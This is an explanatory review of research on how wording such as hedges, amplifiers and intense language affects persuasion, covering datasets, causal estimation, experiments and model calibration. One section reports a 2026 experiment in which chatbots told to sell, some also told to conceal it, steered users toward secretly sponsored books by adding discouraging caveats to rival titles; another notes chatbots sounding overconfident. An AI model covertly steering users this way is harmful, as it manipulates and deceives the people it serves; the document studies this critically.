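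This method measures something narrower than persuasion. The workers were told not to judge whether a claim was true and to set aside their own position, but readers normally consider both when deciding what to believe. About 66% had no view on the topic and 20% already agreed with the side they were reading. Nobody checked whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. An argument can win the comparison even if neither argument persuades any reader.

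The judgements also fit a single scale only after some are removed. On such a scale, if argument A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. On average, each topic had about 400 pairs with a clear winner, and Habernal and Gurevych removed about 35 of them because they broke this rule. The remaining 11,650 pairs are therefore consistent partly because of this filtering. *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (2018) adds that errors can carry over from one step of such a procedure to the next. But it also cites Wachsmuth and colleagues, who found that pairwise judgements correlate with ratings based on theories of argument quality.

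Habernal and Gurevych's best model used a long list of linguistic features and chose the same argument as the crowd 78% of the time. In a pilot, a good individual worker did so about 93% of the time. Length was a problem here too. In *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017) ranked the arguments by length alone, and this ranking correlated slightly better with the crowd's (0.425, where 1 would mean an identical order) than the ranking from the model with all the features did (0.402).

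They also built a model that adds up numerical representations of an argument's words and ignores their order. It reached 82.5% accuracy on the pairs, better than the feature-based model. Its success makes it harder to say what convinced the workers, because the model would treat "flu is common, so get a shot" and the same words in any other order as the same argument.

The workers' written reasons help to explain why length predicts so well. Habernal and Gurevych, in *What makes a convincing argument?*, labelled 26,000 such explanations. According to Potash and colleagues, in the great majority of them the workers say that the preferred argument has more detail, facts or examples, or better reasoning. Because all of these take up space, length is hard to remove from a comparison. If a reply convinces people because it gives a second reason, shortening it to match its rival may remove that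 reason. But a count of hedges in the uncut reply will rise with the extra words.

### Estimating effects from existing texts

When nobody has run an experiment, researchers can try to adjust for the confounds statistically. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, set out what has to be true for this to work. Their main example is whether polite complaints get faster answers. They define the effect by imagining that someone tells a writer to be polite, or not to be, while the topic and everything else stay the same:

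effect = E[Y; do(T = 1)] − E[Y; do(T = 0)]

Y is the outcome, such as an answer within 15 days, and E is its average. T is 1 if the writer intends to be polite and 0 otherwise. The word "do" means that T is set by intervention rather than just observed.

Invented figures show why the difference matters. Suppose a company receives 200 complaints, and polite customers mostly write about mortgages, which take longer to sort out:

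| Answered on time | Polite | Impolite |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Bank account | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All complaints | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

Overall, politeness seems to reduce the chance of a timely answer by 14 percentage points, but within each topic it raises the chance by 10 points. Adjusting for topic gives the 10-point increase, because it compares polite and impolite complaints on the same topic and then averages over the topics.

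In real text, topic is only one of many properties researchers must adjust for, and most of the others are not recorded in the data. Politeness is also hard to measure. A customer may write "with all due respect" sincerely, the employee may read it as a sneer, and a word list will count it as polite either way. Persuaders can control what they intend, but the response depends on what the reader perceives, and researchers usually have only the label a program assigns.

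Pryzant and colleagues show that the effect of what a writer intends can be calculated from the effect of what readers perceive if three assumptions hold. In a study of whether a company answers polite complaints faster, the first assumption is that the text contains everything that influences both how polite a complaint seems and how quickly the company answers. This fails if long-standing customers write more politely and the company also gives them priority based on their files. The second is that readers perceive the politeness the writer intended. The third is that each kind of complaint comes in both polite and impolite forms, because if every complaint about fraud is angry, there is no polite one to compare it with.

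Errors in the program's labels then shrink the estimate. If the error rates are the same for all texts, the formula simplifies to:

estimated effect = true effect × (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)

ε₀ is the share of texts labelled polite that readers find impolite, and ε₁ is the share labelled impolite that readers find polite. If ε₀ is 10% and ε₁ is 15%, a true effect of 10 points would be measured as 7.5 points. This error is fairly harmless because the measured effect still has the right direction.

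The guarantee about direction holds only if politeness always helps or always hurts. That is a strong assumption for persuasive wording because, according to the elaboration likelihood model, whether wording helps or hurts can depend on the reader and on the strength of the argument.

To test their method, Pryzant and colleagues took 17,000 real Amazon reviews and simulated the clicks, so they knew the true effect of a positive review. Their estimates were close in most settings. All the methods became unreliable when labels were less than 80% accurate, which is a demanding standard for persuasion research, given how often Chen and Yang's model misidentified strategies. In one deliberately difficult case, the true effect was a drop of 15 points. A simpler method estimated a rise of 6, while theirs estimated about zero, which was less wrong but still missed a large effect.

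They then applied the method to 4,000 real complaints about mortgages and bank accounts. The estimated effect of politeness on the chance of a timely answer was 3.0% without adjustment and 10.3% with full adjustment. The true effect is unknown here, so the gap mainly shows how much the estimate depends on the adjustment.

### Changing a single word

Wang and Culotta (2019), in *When do Words Matter?*, studied smaller changes and checked their estimates against people's judgments. For example, they considered whether changing "shops" to "boutiques" in the Airbnb listing sentence "There are plenty of shops nearby" would make the neighbourhood sound more desirable.

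For a given sentence, their simplest method finds the 30 most similar sentences containing "shops" and the 30 most similar containing "boutiques", then compares how desirable the neighbourhoods described in each set are. They counted a neighbourhood as desirable if its crime rate was lower than that of its city as a whole. They also estimated how word choice on Twitter and Yelp affects whether readers take the author to be a man or a woman.

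The check used substitutions with large estimated effects. For each website, there were 120 pairs of sentences that differed by one word. Ten workers rated one sentence in each pair from 1 to 5, and ten others rated the other. The measured effect was the difference between the median ratings.

On Yelp, the best method that used no human ratings had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured effects, and a classifier trained on ratings from the other two websites reached 0.78. No method exceeded 0.34 on Twitter or 0.14 on Airbnb. Wang and Culotta's conclusion that the estimates match the ratings well is therefore true only of Yelp. The Airbnb result is more worrying for persuasion research, because making a flat sound desirable is much closer to persuasion than hinting at the author's gender. Crime rates may also be a poor guide to what makes a neighbourhood sound attractive.

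The same word substitution had different effects in different sentences. Changing "boyfriend" to "buddy" affected the author's perceived gender more after "my" than after "your", since only "my boyfriend" reveals something about the author. A single effect size for a word would not show this difference.

Some of the substitutions change the meaning as well as the style. A boutique is a particular kind of shop, so a host who writes "boutiques" when the only shops nearby are a supermarket and a petrol station is making a false claim.

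### Randomised experiments

In a randomised experiment, the researcher writes two versions of a message and randomly assigns each reader to one of them. Skilled arguers, early repliers and loyal customers can then cluster around one version only by chance, which is less likely in a larger sample. The researcher can ask readers how far they agree with the message, either before and after reading it or only after, and compare the groups. The researcher can then attribute a clear difference between the groups to the change in the text.

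It remains uncertain which part of a change in wording caused the effect. The forty-word flu message from earlier contains the clause "so I think you should get a shot". Deleting "I think" removes a hedge and lowers hedge density from 5.0 to 2.6 per 100 words. It also shortens the message to 38 words, which raises amplifier density from 5.0 to 5.3 even though the amplifiers are unchanged. The clause no longer mentions the writer, and a personal opinion becomes something closer to an order. If readers of the shorter version are less willing to get a shot, the cause may be the loss of the hedge or the more commanding tone.

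Other features are even harder to isolate. Adding "according to the county" introduces a source as well as an evidence word. Changing "common" to "extremely common" makes a stronger claim about flu. Deleting "because" usually means splitting a sentence in two. Some experimenters deliberately change several features at once, as Sparks and Areni did for their powerless style. This can test the style as a whole, but a programmer cannot use the result to determine the effect of the hedges alone.

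An experimenter can reduce the problem by having other readers rate the versions for clarity, politeness and strength of claim, to see what else changed. Using many different messages also helps, because an effect found with one scanner advertisement may be specific to that advertisement. Testing features in combination is more thorough, but the number of readers needed grows quickly. Five features, each present or absent, produce 2⁵ = 32 versions, and 100 readers for each would require 3,200 people.

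Randomly assigning whole texts to readers does not remove the difficulty either, because the writer has already decided which features occur together in each text. Pryzant and colleagues point out that Grimmer and Fong, who studied experiments of this kind, still had to make an assumption about the texts' other properties.

Small edits isolate a feature better but are less likely to have a measurable effect. Wang and Culotta chose single sentences partly because they doubted that changing one word would have much effect in a 1,000-word document. A result from one sentence may therefore not apply to a full letter.

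### Different readers

An average effect can also hide opposite responses among readers. If an emotional appeal raises agreement by 6 points in half the readers and lowers it by 4 in the other half, the average is a rise of 1 point. A researcher who looked only at the average might reasonably report that emotion has little effect, even though the appeal changed agreement in both halves.

Readers differ in how carefully they read, what they already believe and what kind of appeal suits them. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) tested whether personality changed people's response to emotional and factual arguments. Conscientious, open and agreeable people were more convinced by the emotional ones. Experimenters cannot assign personalities, so the difference could come from something correlated with agreeableness, for example. The result still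 helps explain why two sound experiments on the same wording might disagree if they recruited different kinds of people.

Readers' existing beliefs may matter more than any feature of the text. Bozdag and colleagues describe Durmus and Cardie's study of religious and political debates, in which readers' prior beliefs often predicted the outcome better than the language did. Readers who already agree have little room to move, and wording may not sway those with firm religious commitments.

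It is hard to tell from a person's writing how open they are to changing their mind. Tan and colleagues tried to predict which ChangeMyView posters would award a delta from the wording of the original post. People who changed their minds used "I" and "me" more and "we" and "us" less, and wrote more calmly. But a model given such clues scored only 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Human judges did no better than chance, even on an easier version of the task in which they chose between two posts.

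### Language models in place of readers

Recruiting people is slow and costs money, so some researchers use a language model to judge the texts instead. A model can rate thousands of versions in an afternoon, and no one has to show harmful propaganda to volunteers. However, its ratings may not match how the texts actually affect people.

Bozdag and colleagues collected mixed evidence in 2025 on using models to measure persuasiveness. In one study, models judged the persuasiveness of debate arguments about as well as people did. In another, models ranked arguments with only about 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing if the arguments come in pairs. Results also conflicted when models tried to persuade other models. GPT models were more persuasive than Claude models in one test but less persuasive in a game of social deception. Newer models may predict human ratings better, but checking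 this requires collecting human ratings.

*The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) compares a language model's judgments of persuasiveness with people's. One model played a sceptic while another tried to change its opinion with different kinds of social appeal. The researchers then showed pairs of the arguments to human workers and asked which was more convincing. About one pair in ten was a check that included an obviously weak argument, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who failed more than a quarter of these checks. The other pairs contained only arguments that had changed the model's opinion, so the comparison can show whether people rank the successful appeals as the model does, but not whether they would have accepted arguments that the model rejected.

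A model's agreement rating also leaves out much of what an experiment on people measures, such as whether a text makes them more likely to donate or get a flu shot. The model is not short of time and has no vote or savings at stake. A researcher can prompt it to answer as a tired nurse or a devout farmer, but its answers then depend on how well it imitates such people, and that has to be checked against real people's answers.

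Length alone predicts crowd judgments of persuasiveness fairly well, so a model that simply scores longer arguments higher could agree with the crowd without measuring the effect of wording. It could then raise a message's score for every hedge someone adds, because each hedge makes the message longer.

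## Hedges

The study of hedges goes back to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that everyday categories have vague edges, so a sentence need not be simply true or false. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) summarises his argument, noting that one job of hedges is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy. For example, "sort of" blurs the category in "a tomato is sort of a vegetable", while "strictly speaking" sharpens it in "strictly speaking, a tomato is a fruit".

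Later linguists tied the term to commitment. Bruce Fraser described hedging as a way for speakers to show how committed they are to a statement. Ken Hyland, who studied hedges in research articles, saw them as part of scientific caution and as a way for writers to anticipate objections and win acceptance from other researchers. Persuasion researchers mostly use the term in this narrower sense of lowered commitment.

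### Hard cases

*Hedged testimony*, a philosophical essay, distinguishes hedges that change how strongly a speaker puts forward a claim from words like "sorta", which make the claim itself vaguer. The same distinction separates hedges from most downtoners. "The train is slightly late" commits the speaker fully to a small delay, whereas "I think the train is late" commits the speaker weakly to a delay of any size.

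Many hedge lists include "about", but the word often doesn't weaken a writer's commitment to a claim. Someone who writes that about 10 million packages are in transit may be completely sure of it, because "about" only makes the number approximate. "May" is a hedge in "flu may be common this winter" but gives permission in "you may bring a friend". "I think" is harder to classify because it can express doubt ("I think the clinic shuts at five"), mark an opinion ("I think the tax is unfair") or soften an instruction ("I think you should get a shot").

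A hedge can be a polite softener. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, gives the example "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", which a teacher could write without having any doubt. People hedge more when they address someone of higher status, such as a manager, and when the consequences are serious. Readers seem to allow for this. In one experiment described in the review, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common, presumably because they suspected the speaker of breaking bad news gently.

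Unlike an ordinary hedge, a calibrated statement of uncertainty must lower commitment by the right amount. If a forecaster says "45% likely" about a hundred events, about 45 of them should happen. Nobody can check calibration from one sentence, and words make it harder to check than numbers do. According to research that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

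Terranova and colleagues measured the vagueness of hedges by asking native speakers of seven languages for a lower and an upper bound on how confident an answer sounded. The average range was about 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least certain phrases higher than most others did, and Japanese speakers rated the most certain ones lower. A generator that translates "probably" word for word may therefore change how sure the text sounds.

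### Weakness or care

One prediction is that hedges make a writer look weak. It comes from the anthropologist William O'Barr's study of more than 150 hours of courtroom testimony, in which defendants and ordinary witnesses used more hedges and hesitations than judges and expert witnesses. If readers associate hedges with low standing or ignorance, they should agree less with a hedged message.

The opposite prediction is that hedges make a writer look careful and give readers less to resist. Someone who caught flu after a flu shot has reason to object to "flu shots prevent flu" but not to "flu shots usually prevent flu." Hedges can also show that the writer is open to correction, and doctors and lawyers use them to protect their credibility.

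Both predictions could be right at different times. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who had hedged declined less. A typical persuasion experiment favours the confident speaker because it asks for the reader's opinion straight after the message, before anyone can find out whether the claim was true.

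### The powerless-language experiments

Early experiments mostly tested hedges as part of the "powerless" style. Holtgraves and Lasky (1999), in *Linguistic power and persuasion*, played people a persuasive message in either this style or a more direct one. Those who heard the powerless version thought less of the speaker and the arguments, and were less favourable to the proposal.

This was a spoken message, and the medium seems to matter. *An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality on persuasion* (Sparks, Areni and Cox, 1998) compared a message presented in writing, as audio and as video. The medium changed the effect of style on attitudes to the recommendation, but not on opinions of the speaker. The researchers concluded that readers had worked through the arguments, whereas listeners and viewers had relied more on their impression of the speaker. A result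 from an audio recording may therefore overstate the effect of hedges in an email.

Burrell and Koper's 1998 meta-analysis found that powerless language tends to reduce persuasion, but this average effect is for the whole style, not hedges alone.

Experiments on hedges alone have had conflicting results. Oba and Berger list the main experiments in *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*. Blankenship and Holtgraves (2005) found that a message was less persuasive with six different hedges than with none. Hosman and Siltanen (2011) found no effect, and Yeomans and colleagues found that hedging can help.

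Oba and Berger attribute the mixed results of research on hedges to treating all hedges as interchangeable. Durik and colleagues (2008), for instance, put both "probably" and "possibly" into the hedged version of an argument, although people are more likely to take an umbrella when they hear that it will probably rain than when they hear that it will possibly rain. Another experiment mixed "I think", "maybe", "I guess" and "probably". If some hedges reduce persuasion and others do not, the result of such an experiment will depend on which hedges it includes.

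### "I believe" and "I guess"

Oba and Berger therefore varied the hedge itself. In two experiments, each with a different group of 111 people, participants chose which of two travel articles to read. The first would take longer for the same pay but came with a recommendation from a supposed earlier participant.

| Recommendation | Chose the recommended article |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
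| This will be a great article | 63% |
| I believe this will be a great article | 63% |
| I guess this will be a great article | 20% |
| **Second experiment** | |
| This will be a great article | 68% |
| Looks to me like this will be a great article | 63% |
| Looks like this will be a great article | 44% |

The drop from 63% to 20% is large for one changed verb. Part of it may come from tone rather than probability, since "I guess this will be great" can sound grudging.

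Oba and Berger's experiment was too small to support their conclusion that "I believe" did no harm. With about 37 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is more than 20 percentage points, so a real drop of 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The gap between "looks to me like" and "looks like" is also uncertain (p = 0.10).

They had expected "to me" to help. It limits the claim to one person's view, which might weaken it, but they argue that people who attach themselves to a claim seem more confident in it. A larger experiment with 400 people supports them. Each person imagined shopping for something like a blender and read one comment calling a particular model excellent, which began "Arguably", "I'd argue", "It feels like" or "It feels to me like". On a seven-point scale of persuasion, the two "argue" versions averaged 4.91 and the two "feel"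 versions 4.25, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The personal versions averaged 4.86 and the impersonal ones 4.38, or about 0.4 standard deviations. (For the first difference the manuscript gives an effect size, partial eta squared, of 0.80. The test statistic printed beside it works out at 0.08, so the decimal point has probably slipped.)

"Argue" and "feel" suggest different grounds for a claim as well as different probabilities. Someone who would argue that a blender is excellent presumably has reasons, whereas "feel" may signal only a hunch. This experiment also had no unhedged version, so it ranks hedges against one another but doesn't show whether any of them works better than a plain statement.

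Readers apparently care how sure a speaker is mainly when the speaker is in a position to know. In an experiment about a used car, a trusted mechanic was more persuasive with "almost certainly" than with "it feels like" (4.88 against 4.53). For a speaker who knew little about cars, the wording made no difference (3.64 against 3.68). In another experiment, an experienced waiter gained 0.84 points by saying "I feel like this is an excellent choice" instead of "It feels like", while a new waiter gained only 0.33.

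*Variations of standpoint explicitness in advertising* (2010) reports that Berney-Reddish and Areni compared hedges such as "likely" with what they called pledges, such as "absolutely" and "undoubtedly", in advertisements for four products and found them equally persuasive. A later study of eight cosmetics claims had a similar result. A plain claim could still be more persuasive than either, since readers may discount an advertisement that says "always" about as much as one that says "in most cases".

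### Hedges, stories and emotions in real arguments

*Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (Quensel, Falk and Lapesa, 2025) examines hedging, storytelling and emotion in two collections of arguments with different measures of success. The first has about 5,300 arguments of up to 36 words, written for debates on topics such as vegetarianism and gambling. Each argument's score is the share of 15 to 17 people who said they would recommend it to a friend preparing a speech. The second has 11,567 comments from ChangeMyView, where a comment succeeds if it earns a delta, which users award to comments that change their view.

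A program counted hedges using a word list and grammatical rules for ambiguous words such as "pretty". Trained classifiers estimated how likely each text was to contain a personal story or express each of eleven emotions.

Each extra hedge was associated with a score 1.1 percentage points lower in the debate collection, but with 3% higher odds of a delta on ChangeMyView. Quensel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty looks unskilled in a formal debate but strengthens an argument in a personal discussion.

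The contrast disappears in their own appendix, where they repeat the analysis with hedge density. A higher density goes with lower scores in the debate collection and with lower odds of a delta on ChangeMyView. The printed odds ratio for ChangeMyView is 0.124, which looks dramatic because it compares a text with no hedges to a text made entirely of hedges. For one more hedge per 100 words, it becomes:

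0.124^0.01 ≈ 0.979

One extra hedge per 100 words goes with about 2% lower odds of a delta. For a comment with an even chance of success, that is a fall from 50% to 49.5%, while one extra hedge in the raw count goes with a rise from 50% to 50.7%. The difference is most likely due to comment length, which also accounted for the raw hedge counts in earlier work on the forum.

The word list also leads the program to mark words that don't hedge a factual claim the way "probably" does. In the examples that Quensel and colleagues print, it marks "should" in "I should have a right to decide", "can" in "Gambling can be addictive", and "don't know" in "I don't know where I'd be without these sports", which expresses gratitude.

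Stories showed a similar contrast at first, with lower scores in debates and slightly better odds of a delta on ChangeMyView. But the organisers had told the debate writers to keep their arguments impersonal, and the program found stories in only 45 of those arguments. When Quensel and colleagues accounted for interactions between features, storytelling was positively associated with persuasiveness in both collections.

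The results for emotions were more consistent. In both the debates and ChangeMyView, arguments that expressed disgust or guilt did worse, and arguments that expressed fear did better. After reading examples, Quensel and colleagues suggest that writers tend to aim disgust and guilt at an opponent, whereas fear appeals to shared concerns. All these associations are weak. The best combination of features explained about 4% of the variation in debate scores. The corresponding figure for ChangeMyView was 1.4%, though the two measures are not directly comparable.

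### Hedging the rival products

In all of this work, researchers either studied hedges on the claim the persuader wanted people to accept or counted all the hedges in a text together. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) also recorded what happened when a persuader cast doubt on the alternatives.

Two experiments in January and February 2026 involved 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books and picked one to receive. The software secretly and randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers varied the chatbot's instructions.

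| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and detection accuracy is the share of those that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most participants scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, though those who did usually identified the right books.

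Someone choosing at random would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade moved people's choices by 34 percentage points compared with the neutral chatbot. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce this effect. The five models did about equally well.

People did not seem to regret their choices much. When offered a dollar instead of the book, 30% to 39% of people kept the book, with no significant difference between versions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion versions.

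To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues developed a list of eleven strategies. Three language models then checked every book description for each strategy, and a strategy counted only if all three found it. In a sample, the models' labels agreed closely with those of two human researchers.

Six of the strategies promote a book and five disparage it. The most common disparaging strategy was "active hedging", which covers caveats, warnings and dampening language. In the openly persuasive version, the chatbots used it 55 percentage points more often on ordinary books than on sponsored ones. The software had assigned sponsorship at random, so the gap reflects the sales instruction rather than the quality of the books.

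Salvi and colleagues then estimated which strategies went with success, using a regression of this form:

Y = α + β₁Δ₁ + … + β₁₁Δ₁₁ + adjustments for version and model + error

Y is 1 if the person chose a sponsored book and 0 otherwise. Each Δ measures how unevenly the chatbot used one strategy in a conversation, from 0 if it treated both kinds of book alike to 1 if it used the strategy entirely in favour of the sponsored ones. Active hedging had the largest coefficient, 20.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.9 to 31.0. Flat, minimal descriptions of the other books came next at 18.9, followed by tailoring the pitch to the person's tastes at 11.8. At the average imbalance of 0.55, active hedging would correspond to about 0.55 × 20.9 ≈ 11.5 points.

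Salvi and colleagues call these results partial associations and do not claim that the hedging caused the choices. They randomised the instruction to persuade, but not the chatbot's use of caveats. For example, a reader might say that long fantasy novels are a chore, then pick something else after the chatbot adds a caveat that a rival book is a long fantasy novel. That reader would probably have skipped the book anyway. An experiment that added the same caveats to randomly chosen books would test whether they affect choices.

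Hedging accounts for less in the comparison between the open and concealed persuasion versions. When the instruction was to hide the persuasion, the imbalance in hedging fell from 55 to 38 points, and persuasion fell by 20.5 points. Multiplying the drop in imbalance by the coefficient attributes about 3.6 of those 20.5 points to hedging. The same calculation attributes about 6.4 to fuller descriptions of the ordinary books.

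"Active hedging" is also broader than hedging in the linguistic sense, because it covers discouragement with or without hedges. It includes both "You might find this one a little slow," which contains a hedge ("might") and a downtoner ("a little"), and "This one drags, and you will want to give up halfway," which contains no hedge.

Even so, the experiment points to a flaw in any advice about the number of hedges in a message. Take two invented sentences of equal length:

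> The clinic has the vaccine, and the pharmacy might have it.
>
> The clinic might have the vaccine, and the pharmacy has it.

A hedge weakens the claim it is attached to, so its effect on persuasion depends on whether the writer wants the reader to accept that claim. Two sentences can contain the same words and have the same hedge density, yet one may persuade the reader to go to a clinic and the other to a pharmacy, depending on which claim is hedged. A text generator that controls only hedge density cannot distinguish between them.

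### Confident models and honest ones

The shopping chatbots had instructions to sell, but models without such instructions have also tended to sound too sure. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it appears" in only 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer. The models of late 2026 are much more capable, but several studies from this year found that they still have trouble matching their wording to their chance of being right.

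One cause is training, since developers usually tune a model with a second model that scores its answers, and Terranova and colleagues note that such scoring models tend to favour high confidence. In their own tests, they asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages and compared four signs of confidence. The probabilities that a model assigned internally to the answer options matched its accuracy best, followed by how often it repeated an answer over several attempts, the hedges it wrote, and the percentages it stated. Some information about how likely a model was to be right was therefore lost when it put its confidence into words. The models were better calibrated in English than in the other languages.

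*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how models express uncertainty when the task doesn't depend on their own knowledge. It gave nine models samples from a made-up prediction, for example about a flood or a drug reaction, and asked them to pick one of seven phrases running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually picked the same phrase when asked again, but their choices did not match the numbers well. They did even worse when they had to describe how certain the prediction itself was. Giving them the key statistics already calculated did not solve the problem, which suggests that the difficulty is in choosing the words. Most of the nine were small models, although GPT-5.4 was among them.

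The test was fairly lenient because the score depended mainly on order. A model that always used stronger phrases for higher probabilities would score well even if it called a 60% chance "very likely".

A program can also correct the wording afterwards. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built one that first estimates how confident an answer sounds, as a probability μ. It then adjusts that figure using the model's past record of right and wrong answers:

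μ′ = σ(w · logit(μ) + b)

Here logit(μ) is ln(μ / (1 − μ)), σ converts the result back into a probability, and w and b are numbers fitted to the record. With invented values of w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, an answer that sounds 90% sure should sound only about 65% sure. The program looks up hedges that express roughly that level of confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer with them.

Across three sets of questions and five models, this improved calibration by up to 58%. However, language models rated how confident each hedge sounds, so people may read the rewritten answers differently.

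A company that sells things through a chatbot has little reason to install a program that matches hedges to the evidence. When the evidence is thin, the program would replace "I believe" with something closer to "I guess", and in Oba and Berger's first experiment that change cut the number of people who followed the recommendation by two thirds. People who use the same chatbot every day can find out that a recommendation was wrong and trust the next one less, but the participants had no chance to do this because they made their choice before reading the article.

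## Amplifiers and intense language

Amplifiers raise the degree of a word, either to a high point (boosters such as "very") or to the top of the scale (maximizers such as "completely"). Maximizers are riskier because they are easier to refute. For example, one empty chair disproves "the waiting room is completely full", but no single fact settles whether it is "very busy".

Several other kinds of wording can make a sentence more forceful:

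| Kind of wording | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | The clinic is very busy | a high degree |
| Maximizer | The clinic is completely full | the highest degree |
| Certainty word | The clinic is definitely busy | commitment to the claim |
| Emphatic | The clinic really is busy | stress |
| Superlative | The clinic is the busiest in the county | a comparison with all the others |
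| Emotional word | The clinic is a nightmare | a feeling about it |

Certainty words are the opposite of hedges, while amplifiers are the opposite of downtoners. "The train is definitely late" expresses full confidence that the train is late, while "the train is extremely late" means that the delay is long. Researchers often mix the two. Hyland's "boosters" are largely certainty words, and Duerr and Gloor define amplifiers broadly enough to include certainty words. They list "amazing" and "excellent" separately, as emotional words that affect trust.

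Most experiments have studied a broader property called language intensity. *Three Language Variables in Communication Research* (Bradac, Bowers and Courtright, 1979) uses Bowers's definition of intensity, which is how far from neutral a speaker's wording shows their attitude to be. By this definition "lethal" is more intense than "harmful", although neither contains an amplifier.

Experimenters have varied intensity in different ways. Bowers changed about 125 words in each 1,500-word message, using words such as "lethal" and "devastating". Burgoon and Chase compared "very bad" with "bad" and "poor". Greenberg used "always" in one version and "sometimes" in the other, which changes the claim. Of these examples, only "very bad" contains a booster, so a finding about intensity may not apply to boosters such as "very" or "completely".

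### Language expectancy theory

Michael Burgoon and colleagues developed language expectancy theory to explain why intense wording sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Its argument has five main steps:

1. Readers learn from their culture what language to expect from a certain kind of person in a certain situation.
2. They also have preferences, so they welcome some departures from what they expected and dislike others.
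3. A welcome departure makes them think better of the writer and move towards the writer's position. Someone they regard poorly can achieve this just by writing more acceptably than they expected.
4. An unwelcome departure leaves them unmoved or pushes them away.
5. Readers give some writers, especially credible ones, more latitude than others.

If all this is right, "extremely dangerous" should help a respected doctor and hurt a stranger with something to sell.

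The third and fourth steps are hard to test because a researcher must know in advance which departures readers will welcome. Otherwise, the researcher can explain any result by calling the intense language a welcome surprise if the message worked and an unwelcome one if it failed. According to AURA Lab's *Language expectancy theory*, a university summary, the theory does not predict precisely where a welcome departure becomes an unwelcome one. *An empirical test of the relationship between expectations, language intensity, and gender* (1992), a University of Arizona thesis, challenges the use of expectations to explain such a complex pattern of results.

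### What the intensity experiments found

The early experiments fit parts of the theory. Bradac and colleagues report three experiments in which credible speakers changed more minds with intense language than with mild language, even when the audience disagreed with them. In the same experiments, intense language made less credible speakers less persuasive. Bowers's own experiment did not show this pattern.

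Intense language tended to make messages more persuasive to people who already agreed with them and less persuasive to people who opposed them. Frustrated or frightened people also responded better to milder wording. This may help explain why calmer words were associated with success on ChangeMyView, where strangers argue against a poster's stated view.

The evidence on gender is weaker. Bradac and colleagues concluded from one 1975 experiment that intensity helps men and hurts women, and they expected the effect to depend on the social conditions of the time. Hamilton tested the theory's predictions about gender and credibility in *The Mediated Impact of Language Intensity on Attitude Change* (1987). In later work on a mathematical model of intensity, the effects held for both female and male speakers.

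That model offers a rival explanation for the credibility results:

attitude change = discrepancy × evaluation of the source × message strength

Discrepancy is the distance between the reader's view and the position in the message. Intense wording increases both discrepancy and strength. If, hypothetically, it raised discrepancy by 10% and strength by 20%, attitude change would rise by 32% (1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32). But attitude change is also multiplied by readers' rating of the source, so if that rating is zero, intensity has no effect. Credible speakers would therefore gain more from intensity even if readers had no expectations about their language.

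Intense wording may make people read more carefully. In two studies, Craig and Blankenship found that linguistic extremity increased how much readers thought about a message. In the second, it also made them more willing to sign a petition when the arguments were strong, and the amount of thought statistically accounted for the increase. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, which holds that careful reading makes strong arguments more persuasive and exposes weak ones. If so, a text generator would benefit from adding words like "extremely" only when the message has strong arguments.

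Readers may also take amplifiers as a sign of high or low status, and researchers disagree about which. Areni and Sparks, in *Language power and persuasion*, class intensifiers as powerless language, along with hedges and hesitations. Yet in an experiment comparing four message styles, people rated speakers who used intensifiers most favourably and speakers who hedged least favourably. A speaker who calls a plan "really, really good" may sound enthusiastic to one listener and insecure to another.

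Intense language can describe, as in "flu is extremely common", or command, as in "you absolutely must get a shot". Commands can provoke reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be restricting one's freedom. *Message effects on psychological reactance*, a set of meta-analyses of 33 studies, found that language threatening readers' freedom increased reactance. The average correlation was 0.20, a modest effect equivalent to about 4% of the variation between readers. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, note that findings on whether reactance reduces persuasion have been inconsistent. These studies concern commands more than amplifiers, so they provide no reason to remove words like "very" from descriptions.

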